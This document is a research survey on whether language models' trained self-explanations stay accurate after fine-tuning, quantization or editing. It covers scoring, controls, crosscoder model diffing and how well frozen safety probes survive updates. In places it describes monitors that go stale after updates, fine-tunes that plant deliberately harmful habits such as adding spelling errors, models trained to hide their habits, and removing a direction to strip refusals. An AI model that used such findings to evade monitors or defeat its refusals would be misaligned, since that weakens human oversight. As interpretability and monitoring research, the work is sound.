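# Do Trained Self-Explanations Still Hold After a Model Is Fine-Tuned or Modified?

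## Self-explanation training and the ways a model changes afterwards

A self-explanation is a language model's statement about its own behaviour, the causes of that behaviour, or its internal states. Models explain themselves unreliably without specific training, so since about 2024 several groups have tried explanation training, in which they establish by experiment what a correct explanation would be and then fine-tune the model to give it. But developers usually go on to train, compress or patch the model, and an explanation that was true before these changes may be false afterwards.

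Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, add a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. Suppose the model answers A with the hint and B without it, and the researchers train it to say, when asked, that its answer would change to B without the hint. Now suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model on ordinary chat logs, which contain nothing about hints or explanations, and as a side effect the model stops following the hint and answers B either way. The old reply is now wrong. The correct reply is that removing the hint would change nothing, but nobody has trained the model to say that.

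The earlier model is the version whose behaviour supplied the training answers, and the current model is the version after the further training. A changed case is a question, like this one, for which the correct explanation differs between the two models.

### How a model changes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model's weights as the mathematical parameters that allow the model to process inputs and generate outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights, saved at one point in training.

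Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts with desired responses and adjusts its weights to make those responses more probable. Explanation training is usually supervised fine-tuning in which the desired responses are explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

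Either kind of training can update every weight, or it can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set called an adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and the dimension the two share is the adapter's rank. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) use adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, to train a hidden habit into a model. An adapter is as easy to remove as to add, unless someone has merged it into the main weights.

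The remaining two changes, quantization and knowledge editing, need not involve training. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and time, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*). It changes nearly every weight slightly but is not intended to change the model's behaviour. A knowledge edit, by contrast, is a targeted change to the weights that should alter one fact and leave the rest alone. After such an edit, a model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

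Explanation training also belongs on this list because it changes the weights, and so can shift the behaviour that the explanations describe. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) noticed a small shift of this kind in *Looking Inward* after they trained models to predict their own behaviour. The labels can therefore be slightly out of date by the end of explanation training, before anyone modifies the model further.

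### What models learn to explain, and where the labels come from

The simplest task is for a model to predict its own answers. Binder and colleagues give the model a prompt inside a hypothetical ("Suppose you were asked the following") and ask for a property of its response, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the wealth-seeking option. They ask for a property because the model could produce the response itself by ignoring the hypothetical and answering the prompt. They label each of about 30,000 training examples by running the model on the prompt alone and determining the property from its output.

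The hint question asks for a counterfactual, so its label takes two runs of the model, one with the hint and one without. Guo and colleagues use the same method on Reddit posts about moral disputes, where they remove an instruction that frames the story, and on requests that a model might refuse or grant depending on the user's claimed role. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, train models to name the word that most influenced a classification, to blank it out, or to replace it so that the classification flips. They find the word by blanking each one in turn and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer falls. The resulting labels, which they call "pseudo-faithful", are imperfect. On a sentiment task, blanking the chosen word flipped the smaller model's answer only about a third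 of the time, though this was still well above the rate for the explanations the model gave before training.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) train models to report how heavily they weigh each factor in a choice. They first fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, each with five randomly drawn weightings between −100 and +100. They then train the models to report the weightings, using the target weightings from the first round as labels. These labels only approximate the weightings the models actually learned, which the researchers estimated from later choices and which correlate with the targets at 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers deliberately used the targets as labels to make sure the training was not merely teaching the models to report their deviations from them.

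Other explanations concern a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to describe what a direction in the activations responds to. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", then "city names" is a good description, and an automated search picks the description that best predicts where the direction is active. They also train models to predict the outcome of activation patching, in which the experimenter copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a model might predict whether copying an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into the run on "Paris is the capital of" switches the output from France to Italy. The researchers get the training label by running the patch and checking the output.

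For habits learned in training, Goel and colleagues write the description first and then build a model to fit it. They pick a topic, say Harry Potter, prompt an existing model to talk like a fan, and fine-tune the base model on the transcripts. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) build 682 such variants across eight categories. One is labeled "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

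All these procedures need a definite set of weights to work on, or to aim at, before there is anything to write down. The training objective in Li and colleagues makes the dependence visible. They minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(\mathcal{M},q)\mid q\big)\right]$$

where *q* is a question, *T* is the experimental procedure that produces the correct explanation, 𝓜 is the model under explanation and 𝓔 is the model in training. Every step of training changes 𝓔. Nothing in the formula changes 𝓜. If 𝓔 is supposed to be explaining itself, the labels and the model drift apart. Belinda Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, a post whose date is evidently a slip for 2026, describes the correct labels as "constantly shifting" and lists the options: regenerate them continuously, regenerate them now and then, or keep the original ones and hope that behaviour does not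 move too far. Regenerating means running the experiments again each time, and common practice is to keep the original labels.

### Reading, remembering and losing the skill

One hypothesis is that a model trained on fixed labels to explain itself learns to read its current weights, meaning that it produces explanations using the same machinery that produces the behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation. Under this mechanism, a model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" works out internally that it would write "Fuji", then extracts the "u". If later fine-tuning makes "Everest" the more likely continuation, the same procedure gives "v" without a new label.

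The rival hypothesis is that the model has memorised facts about one version of itself. For example, it may have learned that it follows hints on law questions and ignores them on arithmetic. Such facts would be stored in the weights separately from the mechanisms that answer law questions, so fine-tuning on chat logs could change the answers without updating the facts.

Only cases where the model's behaviour has changed can distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict the same explanations where it has not. In the changed cases, a model that reads its weights should give explanations that are true of the current model, while a model that remembers should give explanations that are true of the earlier one. A model may also read some answers and recall others, so the proportion matters. Binder and colleagues ran a similar test. They took a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict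 itself, fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to self-prediction questions, and checked whether its predictions changed when its answers did.

A self-explanation that agrees with the current model may still not come from reading that model's internals. Plunkett and colleagues point out, about earlier work on risk-seeking models, that training a model to be risk-seeking may also teach it to describe itself as risk-seeking. The self-description would then change alongside the behaviour without depending on it. This is more plausible for a broad trait with a familiar name than for a claim that the answer to one particular chemistry question would switch from A to B, which is some reason to prefer tests built from many small, specific predictions.

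A third outcome is that the update destroys the skill. Training on new material can erode abilities that the new material does not exercise, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Doi and colleagues mix 10,000 of the model's original instruction examples into 50,000 explanation examples so that explanation training does not damage the model's other abilities. When chat data comes after explanation training, the explanations need protecting instead. Modifying a model can also do milder damage. Wang and colleagues found moderate declines in self-explanations after quantization, in models that had no special explanation training.

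A model that has lost the skill should explain itself badly even where its behaviour has not changed, while a model with a stale memory should still do well there. This difference is easy to miss when looking only at changed cases. Suppose that fine-tuning has made the model ignore hints and has also reduced its explanations to a reflexive "the answer would not change". Those explanations would all be true of the current model, even though it produced them without using any knowledge of itself.

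### Where the skill lives

In the experiments of Binder, Guo, Doi, Plunkett and their colleagues, the model's self-explanation skill is stored in its weights, which a later update changes. Asking whether the skill transfers therefore means asking both whether it survived the update and whether the model's explanations describe its new behaviour.

Goel and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues put the skill in an adapter instead, and attach it after the update. They train one adapter, which Shenoy and colleagues call an introspection adapter, across many fine-tuned variants of a base model, so that each variant, with the adapter on, describes what its own fine-tuning taught it. The update cannot overwrite the skill, because the adapter is not attached at the time, and the adapter cannot hold outdated facts about a model it has never been attached to. It may have learned a general way to get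 from a change in the weights to a description of that change. Transfer means that this works on changes unlike the ones in training, such as a new kind of habit, a different training method, or a model trained not to admit its habits. When transfer fails, the model will probably report a habit it doesn't have, and Shenoy and colleagues add a second stage of training to favour accurate reports over invented ones. This is a less strict form of self-explanation, because attaching an adapter alters the model, so the model that answers is no longer exactly the one under examination.

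A separate model can also be trained to do the explaining. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. They add the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and follow them with a question, such as whether the text was positive in sentiment. They train their oracles only on activations from the original model, then apply them unchanged to fine-tuned versions, so an oracle can detect the effects of fine-tuning only through the activations. It can still interpret these if fine-tuning has altered what the model represents but not how it represents things, but it may misread them if the encoding itself has changed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trains some oracles on the base model's activations and others on those of fine-tuned versions, keeping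 the rest of the procedure the same.

The experiments of Li and colleagues are closer to this last arrangement. They train only the explainer, which can start as a copy of the target model. They acknowledge in a footnote that they use the term "self-explanation" loosely, since training changes the explainer's own outputs. A correct explanation in their setting therefore describes the model as it was before training. On the hint questions, the explainer receives only text, so a later change to the target would not affect its explanations. Their main finding is that a model can learn to explain itself better than a different model can learn to explain it, an advantage known as privileged access. This finding is compatible with either hypothesis about what happens to the explanations when the model changes.

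## Scoring an explanation against the current and the earlier model

Testing whether explanations follow the current model requires grading one set of replies against two answer keys, one for the current model and one for the earlier model. Guo and colleagues build their test around a cue, the part of the prompt whose influence is in question, such as "Hint: A".

1. Before the update, run the earlier model on every test prompt, once with the cue and once without it, and save the answers. After the update, do the same with the current model.
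2. Turn each pair of answers into a correct explanation with a fixed template, such as "the answer would change to B".
3. Ask the current model, prompt by prompt, how its answer would change without the cue.
4. Compare each reply with the correct explanation for the current model and with the one for the earlier model.

Explanation training also changes a model's behaviour, so "before the update" can refer to the model before or after that training. Guo and colleagues compare against the original model, whose behaviour supplied the labels. Binder and colleagues compare against the model after explanation training, so that their changed cases reflect only the later fine-tuning. Saving answers at both points is safest, because otherwise nobody can tell which round of training changed a given answer.

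Sampling noise can also look like a change in behaviour. A model that answers A six times in ten will often give different answers on two runs with identical weights. Binder and colleagues avoid this by always taking the model's most probable output, and Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, sample several times and take the most common answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, are stricter. They sample 30 responses per prompt and count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect only if the rate moves by 15 or less. They exclude anything in between. A simple extra check is to run the earlier model twice and score it against itself, which shows how many "changed cases" appear without any update.

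The current and earlier models have to be compared item by item, because overall rates can hide a large shift in behavior. A model might follow 30% of hints both before and after an update, but follow different hints. Overall rates do reveal some large shifts. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of a medical assistant whose successive versions correctly recommend urgent help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time.

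### The three scores

For test item *i*, let $x_i$ be the prompt with the cue and $x_i'$ the prompt without it. Let $y_{\text{cur}}$ and $y_{\text{earl}}$ be the answers of the current and the earlier model, $e_i^{\text{cur}}$ and $e_i^{\text{earl}}$ the correct explanations for each, and $\hat{e}_i$ the explanation the current model actually gives. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Over *N* items:

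$$\text{current-model match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{e}_i = e_i^{\text{cur}}]$$

$$\text{earlier-model match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{e}_i = e_i^{\text{earl}}]$$

$$\text{behavioural match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_{\text{cur}}(x_i) = y_{\text{earl}}(x_i)]\cdot\mathbf{1}[y_{\text{cur}}(x_i') = y_{\text{earl}}(x_i')]$$

Guo and colleagues call the first score "Self" and the second "Orig". The third, behavioural match, does not use the explanations and measures how much the behaviour has changed. It multiplies two terms, so an item counts only if the two versions agree both when the cue is present and when it is absent. Two versions that agree on 90% of prompts in each condition can have a behavioural match anywhere from 80% to 90%.

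The two models can behave differently without producing a changed case. For example, the earlier model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the current model answers D with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation for both is that the answer would change to B without the hint. When both models give the same answers, the correct explanation is always the same, so the share of changed cases is at most one minus the behavioural match.

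On an unchanged case the two correct explanations are the same, so a reply that fits one fits the other, and the item adds equally to both scores. Subtracting one score from the other cancels all such items:

$$\text{current-model match} - \text{earlier-model match} = \frac{n_{\text{cur}} - n_{\text{earl}}}{N}$$

Here $n_{\text{cur}}$ and $n_{\text{earl}}$ are the numbers of changed cases on which the reply fits the current and the earlier model. The gap cannot exceed the share of changed cases, so a two-point gap might mean that the explanations barely follow the current model, or that they follow it perfectly but the model barely changed. A report should therefore also give the follow rate, $n_{\text{cur}}/(n_{\text{cur}}+n_{\text{earl}})$, the share of replies that fit the current model among changed cases where the reply fits either model.

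### A worked example

Take 1,000 test items, of which the update turned 200 into changed cases.

| | Items | Fits current model | Fits earlier model | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged cases | 800 | 720 | 720 | 80 |
| Changed cases | 200 | 130 | 40 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 760 | 110 |

Current-model match is 85% and earlier-model match is 76%. The 720 correct replies on unchanged cases count toward both scores, so they don't affect the nine-point gap. The gap is (130 − 40)/1,000, because 130 replies match only the current model and 40 match only the earlier one. The follow rate is the share of these 170 replies that match the current model, which is 130/170, or 76%. Its standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 170), about 3.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 6 points.

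Guo and colleagues test the gap with an exact McNemar test, which suits paired scores because it uses only the items on which the two scores differ. Here those are the same 170 replies, which split 130 to 40. If explanations were equally likely to match either version, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a billion tries.

If the update had produced only 20 changed cases, with replies in the same proportions, 13 would fit the current model, 4 the earlier one and 3 neither. The follow rate would still be 76% (13 of 17), but the exact 95% interval would run from 50% to 93%. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty. If one of the 13 replies had fit the earlier model instead, that chance would be about one in seven. The textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, would run from 56% to 97%, making the rate look clearly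 higher than 50%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this use because such error bars are usually far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. It recommends Bayesian or other small-sample methods. The relevant sample size here is the number of changed cases, even if the test also includes thousands of unchanged ones.

Even a good confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Repeating the same fine-tuning with the data in a different order might change different answers and affect the explanations differently. Measuring how much the results vary between runs requires repeating the fine-tuning.

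### Telling a frozen skill from a lost one

Accuracy on unchanged cases shows whether the model's self-explanation skill is frozen, meaning that its explanations still describe the earlier model, or lost. The first row below repeats the worked example, and the other two use invented figures for the same 1,000 items.

| Pattern | Correct on 800 unchanged | Changed: current / earlier / neither | Current-model match | Earlier-model match |
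|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill follows the model | 720 | 130 / 40 / 30 | 85% | 76% |
| Skill is frozen | 720 | 20 / 150 / 30 | 74% | 87% |
| Skill is lost | 360 | 45 / 45 / 110 | 40.5% | 40.5% |

The figure for unchanged cases should be compared with the explanation-trained model's accuracy on the same 800 items before the update. Its accuracy on all 1,000 would be a misleading baseline, because the items whose answers stay the same are probably those the model answers most firmly, and these may also be easier to explain. Guo and colleagues provide a low reference point. They prompted a Qwen3-8B that had not been trained to explain itself with a few worked examples, and its explanations were correct only 14–18% of the time on their three tasks.

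Some of the apparent loss in a model's ability to explain itself is only a failure to follow the required format. A model just fine-tuned on chat logs may answer in a friendly paragraph that the scoring program cannot read. Zeng and colleagues count unreadable replies as wrong so that a model cannot raise its score by refusing hard questions. They also found that base models, which have had no instruction training, score much worse than their instruction-tuned versions, and they attribute this largely to formatting failures. Counting unreadable replies as wrong is sensible, but the share of such replies should be reported with the score, since a reminder about format might restore a skill that seems lost.

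### Controls

A follow rate of 76% sounds like evidence of self-knowledge, but several duller processes could produce it.

Binder and colleagues point out that if a model outputs even numbers 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time. Zeng and colleagues correct for success that comes from guessing the most common answer. Their skill score is the raw score minus the score of a dummy predictor that uses only how often each answer occurs, not the question. A model whose answer flips on only 5% of edits could score 0.95 by always predicting no flip, but its skill score would be zero.

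When there are two versions to compare, the dummy should be scored only on the changed cases. Suppose that replies say only "would change" or "would not change", and that the update mostly stopped the model from following hints. The hint might now make no difference in 140 of the 200 changed cases. A dummy that always replies "would not change" then matches the current version 140 times and the earlier one 60 times. That gives it a follow rate of 70%, close to the 76% in the worked example. Asking for the new answer as well ("would change to B") makes such chance matches rarer, because a careless reply will often match neither version.

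Guo and colleagues compute separate F1 scores for the replies "would change" and "would not change". Each score combines how often the reply is right when the model gives it with how many of the cases that call for it the model catches. A model that reflexively answers "would not change" every time gets zero on "would change", however high its overall accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues report true and false positive rates instead, for the same purpose. When asked whether removing a user's stated opinion would change its verdict on a moral dispute, untrained Qwen3-8B answered yes in every case, whether or not the verdict would change. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered no. Both would score 50% on a balanced test, because each gave the same answer regardless of the case.

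The tester can also take explanations from the explanation-trained model as it was before the update and score them against the current model's behaviour. This catches a coincidence that the other controls miss. Suppose the old model wrongly claimed, on 100 prompts, that the hint made no difference. If the update teaches the model to ignore hints, those 100 claims become true of the current model even though the explanations did not change. The old model's score would rise as much as the current model's, so only the current model's lead over the old one can show that the explanations changed with the behaviour. Guo and colleagues ran this comparison on models that had extra training data mixed in, and the current model scored higher.

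The update might also make behaviour simpler, so that any model could explain it. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a new copy of the original model on correct explanations of the current model's behaviour. This copy scored 78.5%. The current model scored the same against the earlier model's explanations and higher against its own. The new behaviour was therefore no easier to learn than the old.

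Their outsider started from the same weights, so a model from another family would give a more independent measure of difficulty. If the outsider matches the current model, the explanations may still have tracked the update, because the outsider learned from the new labels and the current model did not. A tie would be more relevant to the dispute over privileged access than to whether old labels can stay useful.

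Some checks for simpler behaviour take less work. Binder and colleagues resampled their prompts until the answers before and after training were about equally varied, and their result held. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) predict a model's behaviour from the average measured behaviour of other models alone. They fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B on records of its own behaviour and asked it to predict its pattern of demographic bias. The correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between the other models' average and Gemma's behaviour also rose by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 specific to Gemma. When they trained Llama-3.3-70B with the method of Binder and colleagues, no gain remained after the same subtraction.

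Explanations should be compared with a classifier that sees only the input, because some labels are predictable from the wording of the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a task in which models predict whether their own stored knowledge outweighs a false claim in the prompt. On one version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for Gemma-3-27B. Explanations must be more accurate than such a classifier, trained on the current model's labels, before their accuracy can be credited to the model's internals.

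### Explanations that are hard to score

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, and free-form text is not. To decide whether a response is a refusal, Guo and colleagues use another language model as a judge, and judges make mistakes. If a tester knows the judge's error rates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

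where $\hat{p}$ is the share of replies the judge accepts, $q_1$ the share of correct replies it accepts, $q_0$ the share of wrong replies it rejects, and $\hat{\theta}$ the estimated true accuracy. In practice the tester estimates both rates from a sample with known answers. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.8$, true scores of 85% and 76% would appear as 79.5% and 73.2%. The judge's errors would shrink the nine-point gap to about six.

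That calculation assumes that the judge errs equally often on both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies a difference in judge error between models as the main risk of using one calibration for both, and an update can easily create such a difference. Qwen3-8B tends to refuse indirectly, with a long justification, while one of Guo and colleagues' training sets teaches blunt refusals. If a judge misses one in ten indirect refusals but no blunt ones, 1,000 refusals that changed only in style would produce about 100 false switches from complying to refusing. The remedy is to check the judge by hand on a sample from each version.

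Open-ended explanations of why a model did something are also hard to score because no single sentence is the correct one. Karvonen and colleagues give the explanation to a second model, the simulator, and measure whether it helps the simulator predict what happens when someone edits the prompt. When they trained models to write such explanations, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the models confidently proposed specific experiments and were often wrong about the outcome. The method can be extended to the current and earlier models by scoring the simulator's predictions against experimental results from each, which would require a full set of experiments per version.

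The procedure does not work for behaviours that almost never vary. Safety training makes refusals so stable that Guo and colleagues found hardly any prompts where removing the user's claimed role turned compliance into refusal, and their model never learned to give that explanation. If an update then made such cases common, a wrong reply would show a gap in the original training and reveal little about transfer. Blandfort and Pawar exclude nearly constant behaviours. For the rest, they estimate a noise ceiling, the score a perfect predictor would get given the randomness in the measurements, so that they don't mistake a low score on a noisy behaviour for ignorance. They also had to leave several frontier models out of some comparisons because those models misbehaved too rarely for there to be anything to predict.

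A model's general tendencies, such as how often it abandons a correct answer under pushback, need different scoring. The current and earlier models each have a rate, and the two will nearly always differ slightly. A tester can check which rate the model's estimate is closer to, but only where the rates differ by more than the noise. Results from single prompts can't replace this comparison. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict properties of individual responses, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

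Some explanations cannot be tested through behaviour. A model may report that it answered cautiously because it suspected an evaluation, even though it did not mention the suspicion at the time, and no prompt edit can remove only that suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the best available option is to test a method on questions of the same form whose answers are known, and to take success there as grounds for more confidence in the cases nobody can check. If the model stops reporting such a suspicion after an update, a tester cannot tell from the report whether the suspicion is gone.

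## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

If a model explains itself by reading its own internals, an update can spoil the explanations in two ways. It can remove what an explanation should report, or move it to where the mechanism that produces explanations no longer detects it. Model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model, gives some idea of how often each happens. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018 and compare it to code review, where a reviewer reads only what changed since the last version.

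### Features that two versions share

Raw activations are hard to compare because each number in them usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as features, each of which ideally stands for one concept.

1. The researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. An encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths and keeps only the strongest few. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, keep 100 out of 65,536.
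3. A decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's own direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the rebuilding error.

Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in something specific, such as Python code. The full set of directions is called a dictionary.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. For each text *x* it computes a single list of strengths $f_j(x)$ from both models' activations. It then rebuilds both sets of activations from that list, using a separate direction $d_j$ for each model:

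$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{tuned}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}$$

The *b* terms are constant offsets. If only the tuned model uses a concept, the feature's base direction should shrink to zero, so the relative lengths of the two directions sort the features:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

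A value near 1 means the feature exists only in the tuned model, a value near 0 means it exists only in the base model, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was tuned from. Only four to five thousand features were specific to each version. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand did not. The researchers suspect that the tuned model uses those old concepts in a new way. They call the work preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the version-specific features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to be active on too much text and to mix several concepts.

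Even those few thousand may be an overcount. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, most of them wrongly. The original training penalty increases with the length of every direction, so training can shrink a concept's base direction to zero when the base model uses that concept only weakly. The crosscoder can also rebuild a shared concept from other features on the base side, which makes the chat-side feature look new. The researchers detected both errors by rescaling each supposedly new feature and checking whether it helped to rebuild the base model's activations. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch largely fixed the problem.

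Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the chat model's behaviour these features account for. They put the base model's activations into the middle of the chat model and added the crosscoder's features back. Adding all the features closed the gap in next-token predictions by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they scored. Over full responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference. A list of changed features therefore doesn't fully describe what chat training changed. It also doesn't show whether a concept is new or is an old one that now responds to different text.

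### Old features with new triggers

Galichin and colleagues argue that the second case is the common one. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and used them unchanged on the chat versions. The share of variation that a dictionary failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2–3% when the model changed as well. The loss was about 9% compared with a dictionary trained on the chat model. Earlier results were mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which a base dictionary preserved 98.85% of the performance of Mistral-7B's chat version, while the chat model's own dictionary preserved 99.01%. On the first Gemma 2B, the base dictionary fitted the chat model poorly.

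Galichin and colleagues tested whether the dictionaries transfer simply because the activations hardly change. They examined the 13–17% of tokens where the two versions' activations differed most clearly. Even there, the dictionary's error was only 30–70% as large as the difference between the two versions' activations. But only 10–50% of the features active in either version were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that the features persist but activate in different circumstances. The overlap figures probably exaggerate the drift on ordinary text, since the researchers chose those tokens for their differences.

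Their case study of refusal is stronger evidence because it includes an intervention. For the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, they listed the 64 features that harmful requests activate most relative to harmless ones. Only five features appeared on both lists. They then combined the chat model's 64 features into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. The same procedure with the base model's 64 features lowered it only to about 70%. All these features come from the base model's dictionary, so chat training seems to have built refusal largely from concepts already in the base model.

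A model that explains its behavior by reading its internals could stay accurate despite feature drift. For example, the feature behind a refusal might survive fine-tuning but start responding to medical questions. A model that reads this feature to explain a refusal would still be right. Galichin and colleagues did not test explanations, so their results show only that features often survive fine-tuning, which is one condition for such explanations to work.

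### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training on a single topic or habit leaves a cruder trace in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over the texts. This average is the shift that fine-tuning adds regardless of what the text is about. To translate the shift into words, they insert it into a prompt and read the model's predictions for the next token. They also magnify the shift and add it to the activations while the model writes.

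One of their models had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its shift translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The shift in another model, trained on risky financial advice, translated into "stocks" and "investments". The researchers gave this information to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send five prompts to each version, and asked it what the training had been for. The agent identified the general aim for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. Agents without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

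The shift looks like overfitting. Removing it made the tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. In most cases, mixing in as much ordinary web text as fine-tuning text stopped the agents from identifying the aim of the fine-tuning, though some models then learned the intended false facts less fully. Broad chat training left faint traces or none.

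Most models with planted habits in explanation research are also narrow fine-tunes. A method that gets such a model to describe its training may be picking up this constant shift, and might do worse after an ordinary post-training run. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite weakness in standard crosscoders, which struggle with narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and local. The paper's variant, which prioritizes directions that differ between the two versions of a model, found the relevant features in ten narrow fine-tunes, but it only matched simpler methods that use no dictionary.

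### Frozen probes on updated models

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. Developers use probes as low-compute safety monitors, and a probe stays fixed when the model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well probes work after such updates. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four properties of a prompt: harmfulness, high stakes, the presence of personal information, and whether a model should refuse it. Duan then applied twelve updates and scored the unchanged probes on the updated models, at six layers and with five training samples per probe, which gave 2,520 combinations, or cells. The score is AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

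| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, attached | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
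| LoRA adapter on a 4-bit model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely affected the probes, but fine-tuning often made them stale. The difference is large and holds in both models, but the percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent cells. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only four kinds of adapter per model, and the merged adapters are copies of the attached ones and fail in almost exactly the same cells.

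The property being probed mattered about as much as the update. Large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. Some adapters taught the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which may partly explain the 57% figure. However, large drops were rare for refusal probes even though other adapters retrained refusal.

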